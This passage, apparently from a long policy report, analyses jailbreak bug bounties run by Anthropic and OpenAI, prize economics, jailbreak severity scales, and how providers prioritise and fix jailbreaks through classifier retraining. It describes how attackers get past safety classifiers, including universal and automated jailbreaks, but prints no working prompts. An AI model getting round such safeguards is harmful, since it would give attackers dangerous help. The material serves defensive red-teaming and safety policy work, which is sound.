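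The public demonstration of February 2025 was open to anyone. According to Anthropic's 2025 post on *Constitutional Classifiers*, 13,960 people tried it, and 339 of them passed at least the first of its eight questions. Those 339 together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and it paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

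Entrants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader immediately showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so a technique that partly worked remained just as effective throughout.

In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for each universal jailbreak. The bounty was open for about a week, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic's January 2026 paper covers several later rounds of testing, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. It doesn't date those rounds or give the total paid, so its results can't be matched to the May 2025 bounty.

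The paper compares four versions of the safeguards. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as a jailbreak that gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak must do this for all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts per high-risk jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
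| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | None in the bounty |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | None |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first bounty, which tested a system too strict to sell, or in the bounty on the two-stage version. CNAS nevertheless describes the last row, where more than 1,700 hours of work and 198,000 attempts also produced none, as the first time this had happened with Anthropic's safeguards. The final version's clearest advantage over the two-stage one is that it needs only about an eighth of the computing.

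A bounty that ends with no winner doesn't show that the best attackers would fail. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty hunters had missed these in 569,000 attempts. The final version has a different first stage, so the same attacks may not work on it.

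The result also depends on the threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. Another footnote defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on most questions in a domain. The one high-risk jailbreak in the final version, which took 30 hours to find, got answers to at least six of eight questions. It seems to meet the footnote's definition but fails the stricter test that Anthropic used for its headline result.

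It is also uncertain whether the final version is harder to break than the two-stage one. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the final version. At the two-stage version's rate, they would have found about 1.7, so the difference is weak evidence of improvement. The evidence of improvement over the first generation is stronger, although Anthropic replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards partway through the series.

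### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI runs separate programmes for jailbreaks about biology, for other safety problems and for ordinary security flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person who used a single prompt to get GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. An earlier bounty on ChatGPT agent offered the same two prizes.

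For GPT-5.5, OpenAI cut the number of questions to five and again offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) accepted only vetted entrants, who had to sign a confidentiality agreement. It covered the model only in Codex Desktop, an app for programmers. On July 9, 2026, before testing ended, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6, and made the bounty a permanent private programme.

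OpenAI raised the prize for GPT-5.5 in the middle of the test. It may have done so because nobody had won, or because it wanted more entrants. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether anyone had won by then, and outsiders can't tell how much searching the prize led to. Anthropic's figures are incomplete, but they include hours, attempts and failures.

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March, but the program excludes general jailbreaks. It pays for reports of problems such as hidden text that takes control of a user's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's own secrets, and ways to get around account bans. Reports of ways around bans also help against jailbreaks, since bans slow attackers down. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Few jailbreaks have such steps, because fixing one usually means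 retraining a classifier.

OpenAI gave a similar reason when it opened its first bounty in 2023. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company said that model safety problems don't fit well into a bug bounty because investigating them takes a great deal of research. Google also refuses to pay for getting a model to produce forbidden content, though it pays up to $20,000 for other flaws in its AI products.

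In November 2026 OpenAI sharply raised the rewards in its Security Bug Bounty, which covers software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $172,000 with bonuses. Neither Help Net Security nor Clubic mentions jailbreaks. In one of OpenAI's examples, a flaw that lets someone take over a ChatGPT account with one click would earn $51,577, up from $6,500. The new amount is slightly more than the company offers for a universal jailbreak on biological weapons.

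Advertised maximums are a poor guide to what people earn. In March 2026, OpenAI offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional security flaw, but its average reward over the previous three months was $590.95, according to the news site DIGIT. Its new Safety Bug Bounty had paid for two reports, at an average of $500. A few weeks later it had paid for six, and the average had fallen to $250. The Effective Altruism Forum essay gives as the most likely explanation that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also raises the possibilities that few people were looking or that OpenAI may have been interpreting its rules strictly to save money. It's hard to tell because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects.

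### What a prize buys

Suppose fifty equally good searchers compete for a $25,000 prize that goes only to the first to succeed, and there is a 50% chance that anyone does. Each can expect to win $250. If they value their time at $100 an hour, each should spend 2.5 hours searching, for a total of 125 hours. The provider expects to pay $12,500, the same as it would have paid to hire people for 125 hours at that rate.

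The total time spent searching would be 125 hours whether 500 people spent 15 minutes each or five people spent 25 hours each. But the number of entrants could greatly affect what they find. The one high-risk jailbreak in Anthropic's final version took 30 hours, and five people with 25 hours each have a much better chance of developing something like that than 500 people with 15 minutes each.

The calculation treats the 50% chance as fixed, although it really depends on how long people search. Let V be the prize, c the value of an hour, H the average number of hours it takes to find a jailbreak, and T the total hours that everyone spends. If every hour has the same small chance of success, people will keep joining until the expected prize just covers their time:

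V · (1 − e^(−T/H)) = c · T

If the prize is $25,000 and the rate is $100 an hour, then 125 hours and a 50% chance satisfy this equation when H is about 180. Other values of H give very different results.

| Average hours to find a jailbreak | Hours a $25,000 prize buys | Chance that someone wins | Hours a $50,000 prize buys | Chance that someone wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 223 | 89% | 497 | 99% |
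| 180 | 125 | 50% | 460 | 92% |
| 400 | 0 | 0% | 186 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The first hour of searching is worth V/H, the prize divided by the hours it takes to find a jailbreak, so a $25,000 prize attracts no one who wants $100 an hour if a jailbreak takes more than 250 hours to find. Doubling that prize can much more than double the search. If a jailbreak takes 180 hours to find, the doubled prize pays for almost four times as many hours of searching. If it takes 400 hours, doubling the prize turns a contest that nobody would enter for the money into one with a reasonable chance of a winner. The same prize pays for less searching as a provider's safeguards improve, which is awkward for the provider.

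Real people search for longer than this. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty averaged about 16 hours each, and the 339 in the demonstration averaged about 11, even though there was no cash prize for the first two days. The $55,000 Anthropic paid in the demonstration came to roughly $15 per hour of searching. Many participants probably enjoyed the challenge or wanted to build a reputation, and some may have overestimated their chances.

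Some entrants don't search for jailbreaks. Anthropic leaves accounts out of its counts of attempts if the classifiers blocked 5% or less of their requests, since those people may have joined the bounty to use the model for something else. It later replaced entrants' general credits with access to one specific version of the model.

A provider can get a lot of cheap searching from a contest, but it shouldn't assume that experts will work for $15 an hour. An expert who has a 10% chance of winning $25,000 and can earn $200 an hour elsewhere should stop after about 12 hours, so the people who search longest may be those with the most free time.

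### Paying per finding or by the hour

If a provider pays searchers $100 an hour and a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find, each one costs $100,000 on average. A $25,000 prize would work out to only $25 an hour, which is too little to attract anyone searching for the money. If a jailbreak takes 100 hours, hired searchers find one for $10,000, and the same prize would pay $15,000 more than necessary.

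The provider usually doesn't know in advance how long it will take to find a jailbreak, so the method of payment decides who bears the risk of a failed search. A provider that pays by the hour must pay even if the search fails, whereas searchers working for a prize would then earn nothing. A prize also helps the provider by discouraging people who know they are bad at jailbreaking, who can be hard to identify in an interview.

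Providers can learn more about failed attacks by paying testers by the hour. A contractor can record everything that didn't work, whereas someone competing for a prize has no reason to report failed attempts. A contractor can also test whatever worries the provider most, such as a new feature or a recent fix, even if the work is unlikely to produce an impressive result, while bounty hunters will look for the easiest payout. Anthropic tries to address the reporting problem by requiring entrants to document how they developed their attacks and estimate their hours, but it gets this information only from those who submit something.

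If a bounty pays only the first person to report a universal jailbreak, anyone else who has found a different one has no financial reason to report it and might sell it instead. Anthropic avoided this in May 2025 by offering to pay for each new jailbreak. However, paying only the first person does give people a reason to report jailbreaks quickly rather than save them.

Anthropic also scales its rewards by the number of questions a jailbreak gets the model to answer. In its later rounds it raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for jailbreaks that answered only a few questions, and added 5% for each additional answer at least three-quarters as detailed as an unprotected model's. This encourages people to keep working on a partial success. Scaling rewards this way is sensible for jailbreaks related to biological weapons, but it would be a mistake for hacking if it discouraged people from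 reporting serious but narrow jailbreaks.

A mixture of hourly pay and a payment for each jailbreak is often best. Suppose a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find on average and a searcher wants $100 an hour. The provider could pay $60 an hour plus $40,000 for each jailbreak. The searcher earns enough to keep going through a bad month and still has a strong reason to find something. The provider pays an average of $100,000 per jailbreak, the same as with hourly pay alone.

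### How automation changes the value of human hours

Automated attacks published in 2026 have made jailbreaks easier to find, according to CNAS. Because a computer can try thousands of small variations, trying them by hand is a much less valuable use of a person's time than it was. Inventing new kinds of attack for the computer to refine, or deciding whether an answer is really dangerous, is probably more valuable than before.

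Before a provider pays outsiders, it should run the published tools that search for jailbreaks automatically, so that it doesn't pay bounties for jailbreaks it could have found itself overnight. It should also let outsiders use such tools. Entrants in the final round of Anthropic's tests made about 114 attempts an hour, so some of them were probably using scripts already. If rules or rate limits force people to work by hand, the provider will be testing its safeguards against a kind of attacker who is becoming less common.

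Automation can also make prizes that had become too small worth pursuing again. If a tool cuts the search from 1,000 hours to 100, a $25,000 prize is worth up to $250 an hour instead of $25, before computing costs, and may attract people who would have ignored it. But criminals get the same tenfold improvement. Automation also makes hours of testing a less useful measure of effort, because 1,700 hours of typing and 1,700 hours of supervising an automated attack involve very different amounts of searching.

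### Short and closed bounties

The Effective Altruism Forum essay criticises bounties that last only weeks and admit only people with relevant experience. Someone who is good at jailbreaking but has no track record can't take part, and most users never hear about the bounty. The essay also objects to the narrow scope of some bounties. A person who found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in ordinary ChatGPT would not have qualified for the biology bounty, which covered only Codex Desktop.

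Anthropic's results support the complaint that bounties are too short. If the February 2025 demonstration had ended after five days, the company would have reported that nobody had passed all eight questions. Someone would have had to work more than 14 hours a day to finish the 100-hour universal jailbreak within a week. A short bounty mostly tests whether people can find weaknesses in the safeguards quickly, which is still worth knowing just before a launch.

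Short tests cap the provider's bill and let staff attack one fixed version of the model, so that everyone's results can be compared. But a deployed model keeps changing, and attackers don't stop when the bounty closes. OpenAI's decision to make its biology programme permanent suggests that it found this objection to short tests at least partly convincing.

The case for closed entry is stronger, at least for weapons. An open bounty on biological questions gives anyone an excuse to try to extract dangerous answers, and the provider can't easily tell a red-teamer from someone who wants the answers. Vetting and confidentiality agreements reduce that risk and leave fewer reports to check. This saves a lot of work if the demonstration is typical, since about 98% of the people who tried it didn't pass the first question.

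But vetting by past experience is a crude way to find talent. The essay suggests a test environment without sensitive information, where newcomers could show their skill and a language model could grade them. This seems well worth trying. The demonstration already showed that automatic grading can handle hundreds of thousands of conversations, although its grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions and Anthropic had to regrade two users' submissions. A provider could set its classifiers to block harmless questions, such as requests for the sponge cake recipe, and invite anyone who gets past them to join the private bounty.

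The essay also argues that OpenAI sets its standard of proof too high. For some attacks on AI agents, the Safety Bug Bounty requires the harmful behaviour to occur at least half the time. This kind of rule saves staff from investigating flukes, but it would be far too strict for a weapons jailbreak, because an attacker who can keep trying can succeed even if nine attempts in ten fail. If checking reports takes too long, the provider can ask for a script that repeats the attack a hundred times and count the successes itself.

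## Deciding which jailbreaks to fix first and how

A provider that searches hard for jailbreaks may find more than its staff can fix. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks under the same conditions on four frontier models. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest and none against the two strongest. A team that fixed one jailbreak every working day would need more than a year to fix 300.

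Providers will also keep receiving reports of new jailbreaks. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Safeguards can still be useful, because the proof doesn't cover how long someone needs to find a jailbreak. But it suggests that staff will have to keep choosing which jailbreaks to fix first for as long as the provider sells the model.

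AI providers should consider how long each jailbreak will take to fix, as well as how much harm it causes, when deciding which to fix first. Suppose one jailbreak causes $100,000 of expected harm a day and takes ten days to fix, and another causes $30,000 a day and takes one day. The two cause $1.33 million of harm in total if the provider starts with the first, and $1.13 million if it starts with the second. To minimize the total, the provider should divide each jailbreak's daily harm by the number of days its fix will take, and start with the highest result. In this example, the slow fix should come first only if that jailbreak causes more than $300,000 of harm a day.

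Nobody can reliably estimate the dollar cost of a new jailbreak, so AI companies have started to rate jailbreaks on rough scales, as security teams have long done with software flaws.

### Two severity scales

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own draft, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member had already published a framework with capability thresholds that can trigger extra safeguards. The new scale is for cases where someone gets past those safeguards.

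Both scales cover only hacking and give each jailbreak four scores. The Forum's scores run from 0 to 3. The table compares the two ends of each scale, using Tom's Hardware's description of the Forum's version.

| Score | Anthropic, lowest to highest | Forum, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools, up to expert-level output with severe consequences | Nothing beyond existing tools, up to the abilities of a model without safeguards |
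| Breadth | A single vulnerability, up to many kinds of target or task | One action or target, up to at least two unrelated categories of attack |
| Ease of use | Skilled prompting and many retries, up to a prompt that works on the first or second try | Expert steering throughout, up to an automated attack that a novice can start |
| Ease of discovery | Months of specialist work or a secret kept by a trusted reporter, up to a public technique | Heavy spending or privileged access, up to a technique anyone can look up |

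When Anthropic scores a jailbreak, it distinguishes skill at hacking from skill at prompting language models. Capability gain depends on how much the answers help someone who already knows about hacking, while ease of use depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting. A jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Anthropic also lowers the capability gain score if the model mixes good answers with bad ones and only an expert could tell them apart, because the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

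Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the sum into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding scores is roughly like multiplying risks. If each extra point tripled the risk, a jailbreak that scored two points higher than another on capability gain and one point lower on discovery would be three times as dangerous (3² × 3⁻¹). A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. This fits the idea of multiplying risks, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is no more useful to them when it is easy to find.

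Staff may raise the computed level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when a single answer is dangerous by itself, when no fix is likely soon, or when the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another unfixed one. The ban on lowering levels protects against a manager who wants to reduce a level 3 to a level 2 to avoid weekend work. But it also prevents staff from correcting a level that was mistakenly set too high, and it may tempt them to choose lower scores in the first place.

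The Forum also adds its scores together, and it treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A provider should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, using its usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

The bounty firm 0DIN uses a different formula for what it calls a JEF score. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score is

10 × (0.25·BV + 0.15·BM + 0.3·RT + 0.3·FD)

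where BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique works on, BM is the share of models, RT is the share of forbidden subjects it works for, and FD is the average quality of the answers. A technique that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95. This suits a firm that compares techniques across the whole industry. It is less useful to a single provider deciding what to fix, because up to four of the ten points depend on other companies' or other models' weaknesses, and none depend on capability gain. A technique could score a perfect 10 even if every answer it produced were in a library book.

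### Scoring one report on both scales

Suppose a professional tester spends three months developing a technique that gets a model to find and exploit flaws no other tool can find. The technique also gets the model to write malware. It works only after many retries by someone very good at prompting. The tester tells only the provider about it.

On Anthropic's scale, this jailbreak scores the maximum of 4 for capability gain, high for breadth, low for ease of use and 0 for discovery. On the Forum's scale, it scores 3, 3, 0 and 0, for a total of 6 out of 12. Both totals are well below the maximum, even though the jailbreak unlocks nearly everything the safeguards were meant to block.

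A month later, someone else finds the same technique and posts a script that runs it automatically. The Forum's total rises to 12. The jailbreak now resembles one of the examples for Anthropic's scale, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Anthropic rates that example CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

A provider should probably not let a low discovery score delay work on a jailbreak with a very high capability gain. The discovery score describes how hard the technique is to obtain today, which can change overnight, while capability gain usually changes more slowly. If the provider spends a month on mild but public jailbreaks because their total scores are similar, and the critical jailbreak becomes easy to obtain during that month, it will have no fix for it.

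If a freely downloadable model can do the same things a year later, the jailbreak's capability gain falls to zero, and so does its rating on both scales.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in logging software that a huge number of programs use. It would rate a jailbreak as severe if it had let a model discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. If a jailbreak got a model to do the same thing today, Anthropic would rate it CJS-0, because the flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it.

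### Whether the baseline should move

A provider can save a lot of effort by comparing each jailbreak with the tools available at the time. It doesn't have to spend a week blocking answers that people can get from a free program, and its customers can still use those answers. Anthropic applies the same principle to its classifiers. It wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but it wants defenders to be able to find and fix the rest.

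The baseline is rising quickly as downloadable models catch up with closed ones in hacking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The gap was about seven months in simulated attacks on whole networks, though the institute considers that result weaker because it is based on fewer scenarios.

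A slow fix can therefore lose much of its value before it is ready. If redesigning a safeguard takes three months, and downloadable models catch up with the protected abilities after four to seven months, the new design protects those abilities for only one to four months. It may still be worth building, since the provider can use it on its next, more capable model. But for the current model, a rough fix released this week could easily prevent more harm than a perfect one released in three months.

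A moving baseline lets companies use each other as an excuse not to fix jailbreaks. If four providers have equally capable models, and each model has a jailbreak for the same dangerous task, each provider can truthfully say that attackers could get the same help from the other three. If the other models count as available tools, all four jailbreaks score zero and nobody fixes anything, even though fixing all four would make the task much harder for attackers.

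FAR.AI's results suggest that this is plausible, because the weakest models it tested had hundreds of jailbreaks. Suppose it costs $10,000 to jailbreak one provider's model and $500 to jailbreak an equally capable rival. Raising the cost for the first model to $20,000 would barely improve public safety, since attackers could still jailbreak the rival for $500. If the rival's provider raised that cost to $10,000, attackers would have to pay 20 times as much. The first provider is right that its fix would achieve little, but only because the second has protected its model so poorly.

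A better rule would be to compare a jailbreak only with tools that people can use without jailbreaking them. Search engines, ordinary vulnerability scanners and downloaded models with no refusals would count, but a rival's model that answers only after someone has broken its safeguards would not. Anthropic's draft refers to "comparable publicly deployed resources", which doesn't make clear whether a jailbroken rival model counts.

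The rule should also favour comparisons with tools that nobody can withdraw. If a rival fixes its model next month, a jailbreak that scores zero today could become attackers' best option. A downloaded model stays on people's computers, so a comparison with it will still hold. When Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models in June, its own older models and OpenAI's were therefore less convincing evidence than a downloadable model would be.

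The two scales may also measure capability gain against different baselines. The Forum gives its top score to a jailbreak that restores the abilities the model would have without safeguards. For a weak model, those abilities may be no better than a scanner's, which should mean a score of zero. Presumably the comparison with existing tools takes priority, but the Forum should state this before the scale becomes final. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about nearly the same question of baselines in the dispute over Fable 5.

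### What a severity score leaves out

Software companies have had a common scale for rating the severity of flaws from 0 to 10, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. A high score means that a flaw could do a lot of damage, not that anyone is using it. A newer system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. Organisations that relied on it could get the same protection for about one-eighth of the work.

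AI providers can make that kind of estimate more easily than most software companies because attacks pass through their servers. When someone reports a jailbreak, staff can search stored traffic for similar requests. If they find 4,000 from 900 accounts, a moderate jailbreak may deserve attention before a more severe one that nobody else seems to have found. Finding no similar requests is weaker evidence of how widely a jailbreak is used, since an attacker could have disguised the technique or used it before the stored traffic begins.

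Severity also depends on what a customer has connected to the model. The same jailbreak could make a shop's chatbot say something embarrassing, or make an agent with access to a company's live systems delete a database. Neither scale has a score for this. Resilient Cyber expects that customers will have to adjust for it themselves and, from experience with CVSS, predicts that most won't. Microsoft, in Kumari's summary, advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique.

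Jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons are harder to score than hacking jailbreaks. Staff can score a hacking jailbreak by running the model's exploit on a test machine and comparing it with a free scanner. They can't test a nerve agent recipe this way, so the provider has to rely on experts to judge what a textbook already contains and what a novice would get wrong, and it should expect those experts to disagree. Because the worst outcome is much worse than for hacking, it makes sense to fix these jailbreaks first whenever there is serious doubt about how dangerous they are.

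### Possible fixes, from narrow to broad

Once staff decide that a jailbreak deserves attention, they can respond in several ways. The speeds in this table are partly estimates because providers have published few figures.

| Response | Speed | What it stops | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reported prompt | Hours | That wording and close copies | Almost none |
| Retrain a classifier | Hours to make, often days to deploy | The technique and many variations | Blocks some similar harmless requests |
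| Widen the safety margin | Hours, if staff only move a threshold | Many techniques at once, including unknown ones | Blocks many harmless requests |
| Ban accounts | Minutes | Particular users | Some innocent people lose access, and attackers return |
| Restrict access | Days to weeks | Everyone outside an approved group | Shuts out useful work by people without approval |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | All use of the model | Every customer loses it |

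When someone posts a jailbreak publicly, most of the people who try it will copy and paste it. A simple filter that blocks the exact prompt stops them while staff work on a better fix. But the provider may then close the report and forget that anyone can still get through by changing a few words.

Retraining a classifier is the usual fix, and Anthropic used it against the technique that Amazon's researchers reported in Fable 5. A provider can also add a new kind of classifier. According to Kumari, OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals while it writes. They can interrupt an answer halfway and stop the model from using connected tools. This would be particularly valuable for agents, which can do damage before anybody reads their answers.

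A wider safety margin also protects against jailbreaks that nobody has reported. For example, if a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and blocks those at 70 or above, a jailbreak that lowers every score by 20 lets through a dangerous request that would have scored 85. If the provider lowers the threshold to 50, that request is blocked again, because it scores 65 with the jailbreak. The jailbreak still works on requests that would have scored between 50 and 70, but most of those are harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak because it unlocks requests in the safety margin but not the behaviour the margin is there to prevent.

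Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. It aims to block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. Until it has better ways to identify legitimate users, it also blocks high-risk uses, such as penetration testing, in which professionals break into a client's systems with permission. The safety margin mainly affects low-risk uses, such as scanning public systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction. It doesn't intend to block the last category, which includes debugging and secure coding, so most blocks there are mistakes.

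A provider can quickly block more requests than necessary and narrow the block later. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Its staff then spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate harmless questions from dangerous ones, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that, in its tests, the change cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. People can now use Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or study for an exam. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on dangerous questions, but it didn't say how many more of them now get through.

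Even a much better classifier can't separate every good use from every bad one. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A request from those scientists might have looked just like one from a poisoner. Retraining can't help when two requests are identical and only the person asking differs, so a provider has to restrict access instead. Anthropic has since set up a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified professionals more permissive safeguards for biology.

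A provider can ban an account quickly, even while its staff are still working out what the user did. But the jailbreak works just as well from another account, so a ban is a poor substitute for a fix if the technique is public.

Withdrawing a model is the only response that is certain to stop every jailbreak, but it also ends all useful work with the model, including work by people defending against the same attackers. Anthropic's objection to the recall of Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak seems right when the jailbreak gives attackers little added capability. The objection would be much less convincing if a universal jailbreak for biological weapons were already public and the fix were a month away.

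A provider can use several of these responses in turn. For a severe public jailbreak, staff could block the exact wording and ban the heaviest users within an hour, widen the safety margin the same evening, and retrain the classifier over the next few days. They could then return the margin to its earlier setting. This last step is easy to neglect because staff will be blamed if a jailbreak returns, but not if the classifier keeps blocking harmless requests.

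### Blocking a whole class from a few examples

Retraining is practical only because one fix can block many related attacks. A provider that had to fix each of 300 jailbreaks separately would probably never catch up. Peng and colleagues tested a "rapid response" approach in 2024 by training a classifier on imitations of a single example. This cut successful attacks about 250-fold for familiar strategies and about 16-fold for altered versions.

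In Anthropic's later, more realistic test, where the attacks were newer than the training data, the success rate fell about 21-fold, from 11% to 0.53%. That is much closer to Peng and colleagues' result for altered versions than for familiar ones. One would expect this if human attackers keep changing their methods, and it suggests that providers should plan on a 10- to 20-fold reduction rather than several hundredfold.

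The same retraining raised false positives on advanced biology questions by 3.6 percentage points. If one in every thousand such questions were an attack, a million questions would include 1,000 attacks. The fix would stop about 105 that would otherwise have succeeded, and would block about 36,000 additional harmless questions, or roughly 340 for every attack. If those attacks could help someone make a weapon, this is clearly worth it. If they only produced rude poems, it would be absurd. (The share of attacks is invented, and ordinary questions are much easier to classify than advanced biology.)

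These experiments are relevant to a disagreement about whether jailbreaks can be fixed quickly enough for outside reports to be useful. OpenAI excluded model safety problems from its first bounty because fixing them takes a lot of research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply, in effect, that providers need outside reports to find and fix weaknesses at scale. They point out that simple combinations of public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models FAR.AI tested.

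Retraining can block a reported technique and its close variants within days, though OpenAI is right that no provider can fix the underlying problem in a week. A provider can't train on a technique it hasn't seen. Short-term fixes also compete less with long-term research than it may seem, because if the same weakness keeps being reported after several rounds of retraining, that is good evidence that the design needs to change.

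### What fixes cost users

If a provider receives 10 million harmless requests a day, raising the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points blocks 10,000 more of them daily. At that volume, Anthropic's first classifiers, which refused an extra 0.38% of requests, would refuse an extra 38,000 a day, and its January 2026 design, which refused 0.05%, would refuse 5,000.

Small increases in the share of harmless requests blocked also add up. If a provider receives 10 million harmless requests a day, a fix that adds 0.01 percentage points blocks only 1,000 more of them, but 100 such fixes in a year block another 100,000 a day. Staff should therefore measure both the effect of each fix and the total after it, and sometimes retrain the whole classifier with more harmless examples, as Anthropic did for biology.

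Even when the average is low, the additional blocks may also fall mainly on one group of customers. Suppose security professionals make 100,000 of the 10 million daily requests and receive all 10,000 additional blocks. A tenth of their requests would be blocked, while other customers would notice nothing. Something similar happened to the writer of Resilient Cyber, who asked Fable 5 to find recent research on jailbreaks for an article about rating them. A classifier intervened, and an older model answered instead.

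Some fixes block harmless requests that are among the most useful ones. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted an argument that a provider can't block requests like those in Amazon's report without making its model worse at fixing bugs. The argument is strong for simple flaws, which attackers have plenty of other tools to find, but weaker for a flaw that only one model can find, because the first person to ask that model might be an attacker.

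Sending a blocked request to a weaker model makes a false positive much less harmful. A student who asks about cell division will hardly notice the switch. But a professional who pays for the strongest model because weaker ones can't do the job gets nothing useful. Anthropic admits that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

Classifiers also add computing costs. For a provider that spends $1 billion a year on answering requests, replacing Anthropic's first classifiers with its two-stage design would cut the added cost from $237 million to about $10 million. Lower running costs make new fixes more attractive, because a provider can add a specialised classifier for one dangerous subject without making every answer noticeably more expensive.

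### When an old jailbreak works again

A jailbreak that a provider has fixed can return with a new model. The new model's refusal training may leave different gaps. The model may also understand disguised requests that its predecessor couldn't, so a technique that once produced nonsense starts to produce useful answers. Sometimes a jailbreak returns because the safeguards changed, for example when the provider narrows a safety margin or launches a product that one of the classifiers doesn't cover.

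A provider can catch these regressions by rerunning its stored jailbreaks before each release. It should keep some variations out of the training data, because a classifier that has memorised the old prompts will pass a test that reuses them. The test should also include harmless requests that earlier versions wrongly blocked, so that staff notice if those errors return.

Outside organisations also measure how easily models can be jailbroken. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan runs its own tests on each new frontier model, using attacks from its public red-teaming competitions. It keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. In November 2026 it reported that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

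When success rates are this low, a small collection can miss a serious regression. If the rate doubled from 1.4% to 2.8%, a test with 100 attempts would produce one or two successes before and about three after, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 attempts, the expected numbers would be 14 and 28, which is just enough of a difference to be convincing. With 5,000, they would be 70 and 140, which is very unlikely to be chance. A computer can run the attempts overnight, so providers have little reason to use a small test.

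Staff should also re-rate old jailbreaks whenever the provider releases a more capable model. Other companies' progress lowers a jailbreak's capability gain, but the provider's own progress can raise it. For example, a technique might have scored zero last year because it only got the model to find flaws that any scanner could find. With the new model, the same technique might reveal flaws that nobody could find without it. If the provider closed the original report without fixing the jailbreak, it may still work, and everyone who learned it last year could try it on the new model immediately.

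## Handling reports from outside and deciding what to publish

When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Amazon could phone government officials about it. Someone working independently who finds a jailbreak usually has no such contacts, and has to work out who will accept a report and whether they will ever be allowed to talk about the jailbreak.

### Where a researcher can take a jailbreak

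Suppose a graduate student finds a universal jailbreak that gets Claude to give detailed answers about biological weapons. The student suspects it also works on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

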